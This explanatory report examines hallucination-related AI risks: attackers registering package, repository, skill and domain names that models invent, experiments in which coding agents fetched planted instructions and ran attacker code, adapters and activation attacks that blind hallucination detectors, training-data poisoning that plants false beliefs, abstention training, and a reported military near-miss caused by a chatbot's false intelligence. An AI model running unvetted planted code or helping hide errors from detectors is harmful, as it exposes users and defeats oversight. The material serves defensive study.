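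A related proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest, is an open standard from the company OPAQUE that locks a model's weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

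## Exploiting the false names and addresses that models invent

An attacker can register the names of software, websites and add-ons that a model keeps inventing. He needs only ordinary access to a chatbot and never has to contact the victim. Signed weights and protected memory don't prevent this attack, because he doesn't tamper with the model.

Researchers have studied this most closely in software. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). An attacker can therefore ask popular models programming questions, note which packages in their answers don't exist, and upload malicious code under those names. If a model later suggests one of these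 packages and a programmer installs it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It is a variant of typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a misspelling of a real package's name and waits for someone to make that typo.

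### Why the same name has to come back

An invented name is worth registering only if the model will produce it again. Suppose that people ask question $c$ a total of $n_c$ times, and that the model's answer recommends the invented name $w$ with probability $\hat p(w \mid c)$. If a share $q$ of users install whatever the model recommends, the attacker can expect

$$q\sum_c n_c\,\hat p(w \mid c)$$

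installations.

The main evidence on whether models repeat the names they invent comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT models and 21.7% for open models. There were 205,474 distinct invented names, so each appeared only about twice on average, and 81% of them were each produced by only one model. Taken alone, these figures suggest that an attacker who registered an invented name would have little chance of a model repeating it.

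But the repetition is very uneven. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times on the same model. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. It came back more than once for 58%, and so exactly once for only about 3%. An attacker can therefore tell the names a model reliably repeats from one-off inventions by running the same prompt a few times. Restricting the models to more likely tokens did not reduce the problem, presumably because the invented name was often the most likely answer.

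Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package, so a filter built to catch typosquatting would miss most of them.

### Rates for the models of 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. This is close to the rate for the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages it needed, while Churilov took the names from the models' answers. Unlike earlier open models, DeepSeek did not do much worse than the commercial ones. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026.

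All five models invented the same 104 names. By Churilov's counts, these make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of the mentions of invented names. Someone who registered them could reach users of four companies' models at once. His survey cost about $1,160, and uploading a package is free.

Each of the shared names appeared on average once in about 7,700 answers, so an attacker needs either a great many users or a common question that reliably produces the name. Attackers also can't register all of the names. Four start with a prefix that one organization controls, and PyPI's security team judged that outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier version of the list.

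Churilov did not test coding agents, which can install a package themselves and see whether the installation works. Trend Micro describes a 2025 case in which an agent suggested a Python package and the installation failed because PyPI had nothing under that name. Such an error protects the user only until an attacker registers the name. The installation then succeeds, and the agent gets no error message that would prompt it to check the package again.

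### Invented repositories and skills

Agents also invent addresses for things that do exist. A programmer might ask one to download a popular project from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and give only the project's name. The full address also includes the owner's name, so the agent has to supply it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that six models got the owner wrong for 92% of recent popular projects. Some of the false addresses were free for anyone to register.

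The researchers then acted as attackers. They found false addresses that models often produced, registered them, and put instructions there for the agent to follow. They did the same with skills, which are files of instructions that give an agent new abilities. The table shows how often the agent fetched what they had planted and how often it then ran their code. The OpenClaw tests used skills and the others used projects.

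| Agent | Model | Fetched it | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

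These rates don't measure how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work, because the researchers picked names that models get wrong. The samples are also small. Still, the results show that agents with internet access often didn't look up the right address.

Popular new projects suit the attacker particularly well. Many people ask for them, and the model is likely to guess the owner because its training data contain little or nothing about them.

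### Invented web addresses

A chatbot can make up a website too. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 913 brands, some of them in government. Two small models answered 685,339 prompts with 2.1 million different addresses, about 37% of which were dead. Making the models' output less random did not help, as 35% of the addresses were dead at the lowest setting and 33% at a normal one.

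Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so the 37% is not a rate for ordinary use. One prompt asked for the administrators' dashboard of a postal service's online shop.

Unit 42's most striking number is also doubtful, because it conflicts with another figure in the report. Unit 42 counts about 250,000 unregistered domains (the part of a web address that somebody has to register) that an attacker could buy. But it classes only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,600, as being on domains that didn't exist, and the rest as invented pages or subdomains of existing sites. The two counts can't both be right as stated. Perhaps some of the invented subdomains belonged to domains that were also invented, as in one of the report's examples.

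Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains. In at least four cases, someone registered one between 23 and 51 days after a model first produced it, and used it to imitate a postal service or a betting company. One site offered a malicious Android app. Another stole card details, and its builder had written the software with an AI coding assistant.

From this Unit 42 concludes that criminals are "actively weaponizing" invented domains, but the cases don't show that the attackers got the names from a model or that a chatbot sent anyone to the sites. The assistant's session logs, as Unit 42 describes them, concern copying the shop and writing the code, not choosing the domain. A brand's name followed by "login" is an obvious choice for anyone imitating a company, and a watchlist of 250,000 plausible names will include some that criminals think of without a model. One case suggests this happened,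 because the attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025, about two months before one of the two models came out.

A fairer test would compare how often people register names on the watchlist with how often they register equally plausible names that no model produced.

### What has happened so far

Researchers have registered invented names themselves, without harmful code, to see who would use them. The security researcher Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that several models kept recommending. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido, and the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the false installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects. Automated systems download every new package, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package for comparison.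 ITPro covered this test under the headline *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, although only Lanyado exploited the hallucination in the test.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered react-codeshift, a package name that blends the names of two real packages, in January 2026. The name first appeared in October 2025 in a set of 47 agent skills that a language model had written, and it spread to 237 GitHub projects as people copied the files. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, the package was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but he infers it from the download pattern, and there were only about a dozen such downloads over five days.

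The case matters more for how the name spread, because once people had copied it into hundreds of files, an agent could act on it even if no model invented it again.

Reports of malicious use are harder to pin down, because writers apply the label loosely:

- Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, covers a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. The names were plausible in the way that invented ones are, but people can make up plausible names too.
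- A summary by OpenSourceMalware, which keeps a database of malicious software, presents the npm package Events Channel, with 168,000 downloads, as a hallucinated name that attackers used. In the recorded discussion that it summarizes, one of the hosts calls the package a confirmed typosquat.
- The malicious package unused-imports targets developers who confuse it with the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports, according to DZone. That confusion doesn't require a model.
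- Google's AI Overview once recommended a malicious npm package, as the AI Incident Database records, but the package was an existing typosquat that the system repeated, not a name it had invented.

The closest thing to a complete attack is a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. Churchill (2026) reports in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that an agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malicious code. The engineer looked it up, saw that it was a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account is second-hand, and Softjourn does not appear to have published an incident report.

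Churilov has the best systematic evidence, partly because his list of the names that all five models invent was mistakenly left public from April to November 2026. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the list, with an empty package, and 24 of the 2,178 invented names he had not published, a rate of about 1% in both cases. At least one of the 24 packages contained malware, and he did not inspect the contents of 22 others. The public list did not noticeably increase registrations, which suggests that attackers were not hunting eagerly for such names. This evidence is weak, though, because few people may have seen the list and the study could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10%.

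He also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before his test. Some of these may be old typosquats, so this finding doesn't show that anyone took a name from a model.

No public incident report appears to document the whole chain, in which a model invents a name, an attacker registers it for that reason, and a victim installs the package on the model's advice. The claim that attackers actively exploit invented names is therefore unproven, but it could still be true. Installation records normally list the package but not who suggested it, so a victim might never learn that the name came from a chatbot.

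### What the defences leave open

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, catches only the harmless names, those that nobody has registered yet. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four package names that a study had reported as models' inventions, and PyPI had a package under every one. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may, for example, suggest tabula, an unrelated program last updated in 2012, instead of tabula-py. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed as poor-quality lookalikes. Churilov's rates leave out these errors because he counts only names that didn't exist when the model wrote them.

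Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that assesses a package by its name and registry entry. But an attacker controls much of that entry. PyPI does not verify the author details listed for a package, as one of OpenSourceMalware's hosts complains.

Developers can also try to stop models from inventing names. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names while the model is writing them. Any such method needs a list of valid names, and if the list comes from the public registry, an attacker can add a name to it by uploading a package. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two models on valid answers only. For one of them, a DeepSeek model, the rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved on the first try also fell, from 51% to 25%.

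Registries and companies could reserve the names that models are most likely to invent before attackers do. For packages, this seems to offer a lot of protection for little effort, since the 104 shared names account for so many of the invented mentions. The work would have to continue indefinitely, because new models will invent new names. Reserving domains would be much more expensive, because somebody has to pay for them every year.

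A waiting period, during which an organization refuses newly published packages, would probably have stopped the package at Softjourn. It gives less protection against an attacker who registers a name early and waits. Events Channel was still available in June 2026, more than a week after one of OpenSourceMalware's hosts had reported it.

The strictest defence is to block every package that isn't on an approved list. This stops invented names whether or not anyone has registered them, provided that whoever approves additions doesn't rely on the model's recommendation. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and point out that they need constant updating. The lists also don't help when attackers take over a genuine, approved package. In one week of May 2026, takeovers of genuine packages made up 60% to 65% of the new entries in OpenSourceMalware's database. An agency can also restrict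 its agents to approved websites and skills, but an analyst who needs the open web will still have to check whether an address in a chatbot's answer belongs to the organization named there.

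## Detecting false answers and training models to abstain

An analyst who gets a long answer from a chatbot can't check every name, date and web address in it. Detection software is designed to flag the statements most likely to be false, and some developers train models to abstain more often. Most of this work concerns accidental errors, but a few recent experiments also test what happens when someone has interfered with the model.

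### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar and colleagues built their detection method, semantic entropy, on this. Software puts the same question to the model ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The software then calculates

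$$SE(q) = -\sum_j p(C_j)\log_2 p(C_j),$$

where $p(C_j)$ is the share of answers in group $C_j$. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and Toronto again. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.5 bits, which is a warning. If the model answers "Toronto" ten times out of ten, there is one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the entropy is zero as well. Ten correct answers of "Ottawa" also give zero, and the method can't tell the two cases apart.

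Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69. The method sometimes raises false alarms when answers differ only in precision, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreement. It also requires generating ten extra answers per question, and for long texts the software has to split the text into claims and write new questions about each one.

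Li and colleagues found that about 12% of hallucinations by LLaMA3-8B, a small model, were identical in all ten answers. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn". They may make up a larger share of errors in today's best models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's few failures on Kelly and colleagues' tasks nearly always recurred. However, most failures in that test were not invented facts.

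Li and colleagues tried to make repeated errors easier to detect by training models to phrase the same right answer in many ways. Afterwards, the models' wrong answers varied more in meaning, while their right answers varied mainly in wording. The AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers to trivia questions rose from 0.73 to as much as 0.84, although most gains were smaller. The method presumably works when a model was already unsure but kept giving the same answer. It should help less with a falsehood learned from an attacker's documents, because the model may not be unsure about it.

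Errors can also become more consistent within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked statements by Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights against the web. A claim was 1.1 to 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size. These follow-on errors were almost four times as common as the first errors in a run, but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. Once an invented title is in the context, the model can generate a matching invented year fairly consistently. A forged detail in the user's question might have the same effect, but Chakrabarti did not test that.

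Another option is to reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur under any wording. Rewording might therefore undo an attack like SECA, which depends on finding one harmful wording. It should do little against planted documents, because rewording the question before the search only slightly weakened the attack by Zou and colleagues.

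### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of error in a model's activations. The simplest kind calculates, for each token $i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(w^{\top} h_i + b).$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for that token at one layer, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe needs white-box access, but it adds almost no computation and can flag an invented name while the model is still generating text.

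In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 answers in which another model had used web search to mark invented names, dates and references. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. With each detector set to flag 10% of the genuine items, the probe caught 72% of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39%.

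These probes are designed to detect invented items. They are less suited to false statements about real ones, such as a sentence that puts a real admiral in command of the wrong fleet. Obeso and colleagues built a system that stopped and abstained whenever a probe's score passed a threshold, but it lost about half of the correct answers when it achieved a meaningful reduction in hallucinations. They consider the method too unreliable for high-stakes use.

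### Attacks on the detectors

An attacker who can alter a model can also hide the signs that probes detect. In *CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a small adapter trained to make the model's uncertainty, activations and attention less revealing. The researchers ran the same detectors on the original and altered models while both processed identical answers, some of them hallucinated. The table shows the detectors' AUROC before and after the alteration.

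| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Attention patterns | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.47 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.62 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.69 → 0.46 |
| Probe of changes between layers | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.77 → 0.60 |

Several detectors did no better than chance afterwards, but none was very good to begin with. At least one other figure in the study must be wrong, because the probe of changes between layers is reported to catch 98% of Llama-2's hallucinations with 5% false alarms, which is impossible for a detector with an AUROC of 0.71. The general pattern appears in all four models tested, so it probably holds even if some numbers are wrong.

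The adapter hides falsehoods but doesn't create them, so an attacker would need to combine it with something that does. The detectors also stayed the same while the model changed. Training a new probe on the altered model might recover some of the lost detection ability, but a defender who doesn't know about the adapter has little reason to do that.

*H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that does push a model towards hallucination, by changing its activations as it runs. The defender's probe picked up less than 10% of the change. Both attacks require the ability to modify the model or the software running it, so someone who can only publish web pages couldn't use either.

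Min and colleagues suggest using a separate, unaltered model to check answers. This looks feasible because Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. However, the agency would have to run every answer through a second model, and neither group tested this arrangement against an attacker.

### Falsehoods that look like knowledge

An attacker who plants a falsehood in training may not need to hide anything. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true and as many ordinary web texts. Some claims were plausible, such as one about a golfer's decision in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

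They then applied probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classed the planted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false, except when the planted claims were the most absurd. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to find planted falsehoods. These probes found most of them, but missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. An intelligence agency should worry most about such claims, since many of its questions concern recent events.

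Telling Qwen3-32B to reason for longer and to question its own knowledge didn't help much either. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, the model kept its six planted beliefs about as often as before.

However, the researchers controlled the training and used 40,000 documents, far more than the 250 that taught models to produce gibberish, so their results don't show that an outsider with a few hundred web pages could plant a claim this firmly. Editing the weights directly worked much less well. The method they tested, a relative of ROME, often changed one aspect of a fact without changing what followed from it. This supports testing a suspect model with questions about related facts.

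A false claim in the prompt may be easier to detect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated the activations of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent when the prompt contained a false statement, unless the model had been trained on that statement. If the same holds for retrieved documents, the activations of a model that was not trained on a planted page's false claims might show signs that the claims are false, even while the model repeats them.

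Two findings give reason for doubt. Slocum and colleagues' probes classed most claims from persuasive prompts as true, so the result seems to depend on the claim, the prompt and how the activations are read. Training can also remove the sign. To put models in believable test situations, Sutradhar and Roger trained one on thousands of false facts that each appeared in its prompt. The model then showed little sign of rejecting new false facts presented in the same way.

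### Checking claims against sources

Some detectors compare a model's answer with outside evidence instead of relying on the model's own uncertainty. A typical system splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls this the most direct way to catch an error that a model repeats confidently. But the paper sorts errors into types retrospectively, and its sorting doesn't tell a user which check a new answer needs. An agency would therefore have to check confident answers too.

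According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can contain tens of claims, and checking each one takes several searches and several calls to a model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) states that slow searches and gaps in the available sources limit the real-time use of systems that check claims this way.

Obeso and colleagues labelled their training data using Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. To test its accuracy, they inserted 904 errors into rewritten passages from Wikipedia. It found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It would probably do worse on obscure subjects, since those on Wikipedia are well documented.

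Source checking should be the best of these methods against altered weights, because hiding signs of a false answer inside the model doesn't change the evidence outside it. Min and colleagues recommend it for that reason but did not test it. When the attacker has planted a document, source checking fails if the checker uses the same documents the model read, because the false answer matches its source, as in the FaithEval scoring of Sharma and colleagues.

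A checker that runs its own search has a better chance of finding the true account. But such a checker is itself a search agent, and Shah and Ozgur found that a single false page can mislead a search agent. On an obscure subject, the attacker's page may be the only one the checker finds. None of the detection experiments described here planted false pages for a checker, so the size of this weakness is unknown. Filters that remove planted texts before the model reads them would also help the checker, as would a collection of sources that the attacker can't write to.

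### When most alerts are false

A detector that catches 70% of errors and flags only 10% of correct statements sounds useful, and it roughly matches the best probes of Obeso and colleagues. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 names, dates and references, of which 20 are wrong. The detector catches 14 of the 20. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct ones, so 98 of its 112 alerts, or 88%, are false. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items are wrong, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the correct ones, the share of alerts that are real is

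$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 200 of the 1,000 items were wrong instead of 20, the same detector would produce 140 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Improving the model therefore makes each alert less likely to be correct, even though the detector is unchanged.

At the rates Obeso and colleagues measured, sending the 112 flagged items to the web checker would cut the false alarms to about 15 and leave about 11 of the 20 real errors flagged. The other nine would go undetected. The agency would pay for 112 checks instead of 1,000. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because the probe was trained on the checker's labels.

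The probe is less likely to catch a planted falsehood if the model's activations look the same as they do for a true statement. It would then have about a 10% chance of flagging the falsehood, the same as for any true statement, and any alert would appear alongside 98 false alarms.

### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also train a model to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know", and researchers have since used such scores as training rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

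Training has the model answer each question several times, then adjusts its weights to favour the answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one invented answer. If the reward counts only accuracy, both get −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher, so abstaining becomes more likely. If the group instead contains an abstention and a right answer, the right answer scores higher, so the model has no incentive to abstain on questions it can answer.

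The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval, averaged over four question sets. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with accuracy-only training, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by about 8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29. That trade-off suits an agency that prefers no answer to a false one. The result was less favourable without retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but so did its right answers, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

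Training of this sort can go badly wrong. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where training adjusts $v$. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and a wrong one costs $L$ points, the push on $v$ is

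$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,q-(1-q)L-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the average score for answering. The term with $\beta$ is a restraint that developers normally add to keep the model close to its starting point $v_0$. The factor outside the brackets, $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. So if the model starts by answering too much and losing points, training pushes it towards abstention, and by the time it answers almost nothing, training can barely move it back.

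The developer may not notice that a model has learned to decline every question, because this scores zero, which is better than the negative score the model started with. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-weight model in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-weight model eventually escaped this collapse. Wei and colleagues trained models successfully with a similar reward, so collapse is possible but not certain.

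Comparing responses within groups creates a subtler problem. When the model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and the result of the standard calculation then doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5, intending the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, may instead train it towards a threshold of 50%.

Che and colleagues' solution is to make the model always answer and also report its confidence $c$. The report earns

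$$1-(Y-c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model gets the highest average score by reporting its true chance of being right. Software then withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. An agency could require 90% for a warning about an attack and 60% for background reading, without retraining the model. In the experiments, this training improved accuracy and calibration and led to more answers.

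A model's reported confidence still depends on how reliable its sources were in training. If clear statements in retrieved documents were nearly always true, the model is likely to report high confidence in a false one planted by an attacker. Developers could add poisoned documents to the training questions and penalize the model for relying on them. But if the model learned to abstain whenever its sources conflict, an attacker could stop it from answering questions on a subject by publishing a page that contradicts the true ones.

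## How a false answer reaches a military or intelligence decision

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo to an analyst, and as a result US forces put aircraft in the air and prepared to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. No one has reported that an adversary played any part, so this was apparently an ordinary mistake.

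### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had intelligence about the ship's manifest (its list of cargo) and asked a chatbot about it. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of the story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), then answered that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme.

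The analyst did not notice the error, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. This should have been the first check on the answer. The analyst could have asked which line of the manifest or which intercept supported it, and then read that source.

Next the analyst used AI again, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This step probably caused much of the harm, because a report in the usual format looks like the work of a trained person who has weighed the sources. Anyone reading a chatbot transcript would have known where the claim came from and could have discounted it. Officials learned of the AI's role only when they investigated later, so the report evidently didn't label it clearly.

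The report then circulated within the military, and commanders treated it as accurate. At this point someone could have asked whether other evidence, such as port records or another agency's reporting, supported the claim. The planning continued, whether or not anyone asked.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account at length. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

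Officials caught the error by going back to the underlying intelligence. This needed no special technology, and the analyst could have done it before writing anything. It matters whether a routine review or one official's hunch prompted them to look again, because a routine review would have caught the next error too.

### What the story can bear

The basic sequence of events is credible but officially unconfirmed. Four sources are a decent basis for a news report, but all four are anonymous, and the strongest statements come from one, who called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that US Central Command, which runs operations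 in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP.

Whether boarding the ship would have led to war is more speculative. It would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but crises between nuclear powers usually stop short of fighting, and officials might have cancelled the boarding for some other reason.

Many outlets ran the story, but they were all retelling CNN's account, so their coverage adds little evidence. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting and train themselves to look for it. Retelling also introduces errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's account that analyst wrote the report.

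The type of error the chatbot made is also uncertain. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* calls it a hallucination, which may be right. If the manifest listed, say, industrial pumps and the model called them centrifuge parts, that would be an intrinsic hallucination. If an intercept contained a mistaken rumour about the cargo and the model repeated it, the model was faithful to a bad source. Telling these apart would require the analyst's prompt, the retrieved material and the answer. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though an official told the network that a government one would probably be a copy of a commercial product with intelligence data added.

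US officials also told CNN that the military had encountered other hallucinations. They gave no public count, and any count would probably miss nearly all the cases in which a chatbot reports a real threat as harmless. If a chatbot finds weapons on a harmless ship, the report raises an alarm and somebody eventually checks it, but nobody sends aircraft or investigates when it describes a ship full of weapons as carrying machine parts.

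### Who uses these tools

About three years before ChatGPT's release, a Silicon Valley firm collected and analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for US intelligence agencies, with results that far exceeded what people had found alone, according to Fortune (2024). By 2024, the Associated Press reported, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarizes open-source material and answers questions about it.

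AI use has since spread from summarizing open sources to working with secret ones and supporting operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for making the military "AI-first". According to The Jerusalem Post, the memo announcing it promised leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, "at all classification levels". Schuler adds that the plans range from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Officials also use AI for budgets, logistics and supply chains, where a wrong answer usually costs money but doesn't kill anyone.

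The best-known operational system is Maven, which the US military uses to find and prioritize targets. In March 2026 Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's Claude was among the language models installed on a system linked to Maven and had become central to US operations against Iran. TechSpot attributes AI's possible role in the strike on a school in Minab during that war to outdated information, and the strike is not an established case of hallucination. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version of Maven for its operational command, and listed large language models among the system's features.

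These figures reflect access and ambition more than daily use. Many of the three million people with access to a chatbot may use it for tasks like editing emails. Decentralized adoption matters more for safety. Different parts of the US government use different tools under different rules, officials told CNN, and there is no single standard for verifying the output. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable and reliable and make personnel responsible for exercising judgment. But requiring traceability doesn't settle practical questions, such as whether an analyst should attach the chatbot's sources to a report.

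### Invented radars, missiles and bases

A month before CNN's story, engineers in China had warned about much the same problem. *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a paper by specialists at a Chengdu institute that belongs to the state aircraft maker AVIC and helped develop the J-20 fighter. They worry about using language models to process military information because the models fill gaps with invented details, such as a radar's range or frequencies, or an aircraft's payload. The numbers are plausible and the terminology is correct, so a specialist can't spot the error just by reading.

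A false answer could affect a military aircraft's design, long before the aircraft flies. Designers study the threats it will face to decide how stealthy it must be, what sensors it needs and how far it must fly. If a model fabricates a radar's detection range, engineers may optimize the design against a threat that does not exist. In intelligence work, a model can fabricate a base, a unit or a troop movement. Analysts might then enter this information into a simulation, which will calculate the enemy's options based on forces that are not there.

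These examples show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. They are plausible given what causes hallucinations. Public text seldom mentions obscure facts such as the working frequency of a foreign radar, and some of what is published is guesswork or deliberate misdirection. A model's score on general questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on such details. An agency could measure that accuracy by asking the model about equipment from the agency's own country, for which it has the right answers.

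The engineers propose connecting models to vetted military databases. They also point out that militaries want language models because nobody has time to read everything, and that relying on specialists to recheck every fact would use up much of the time saved.

How much disappears depends on the task. Let $H$ be the time it takes to write a report by hand, $D$ the time to produce a draft with AI, $n$ the number of facts in it and $t$ the time to check one. An analyst who checks a share $s$ of the facts saves time only if

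$$D + s\,n\,t < H.$$

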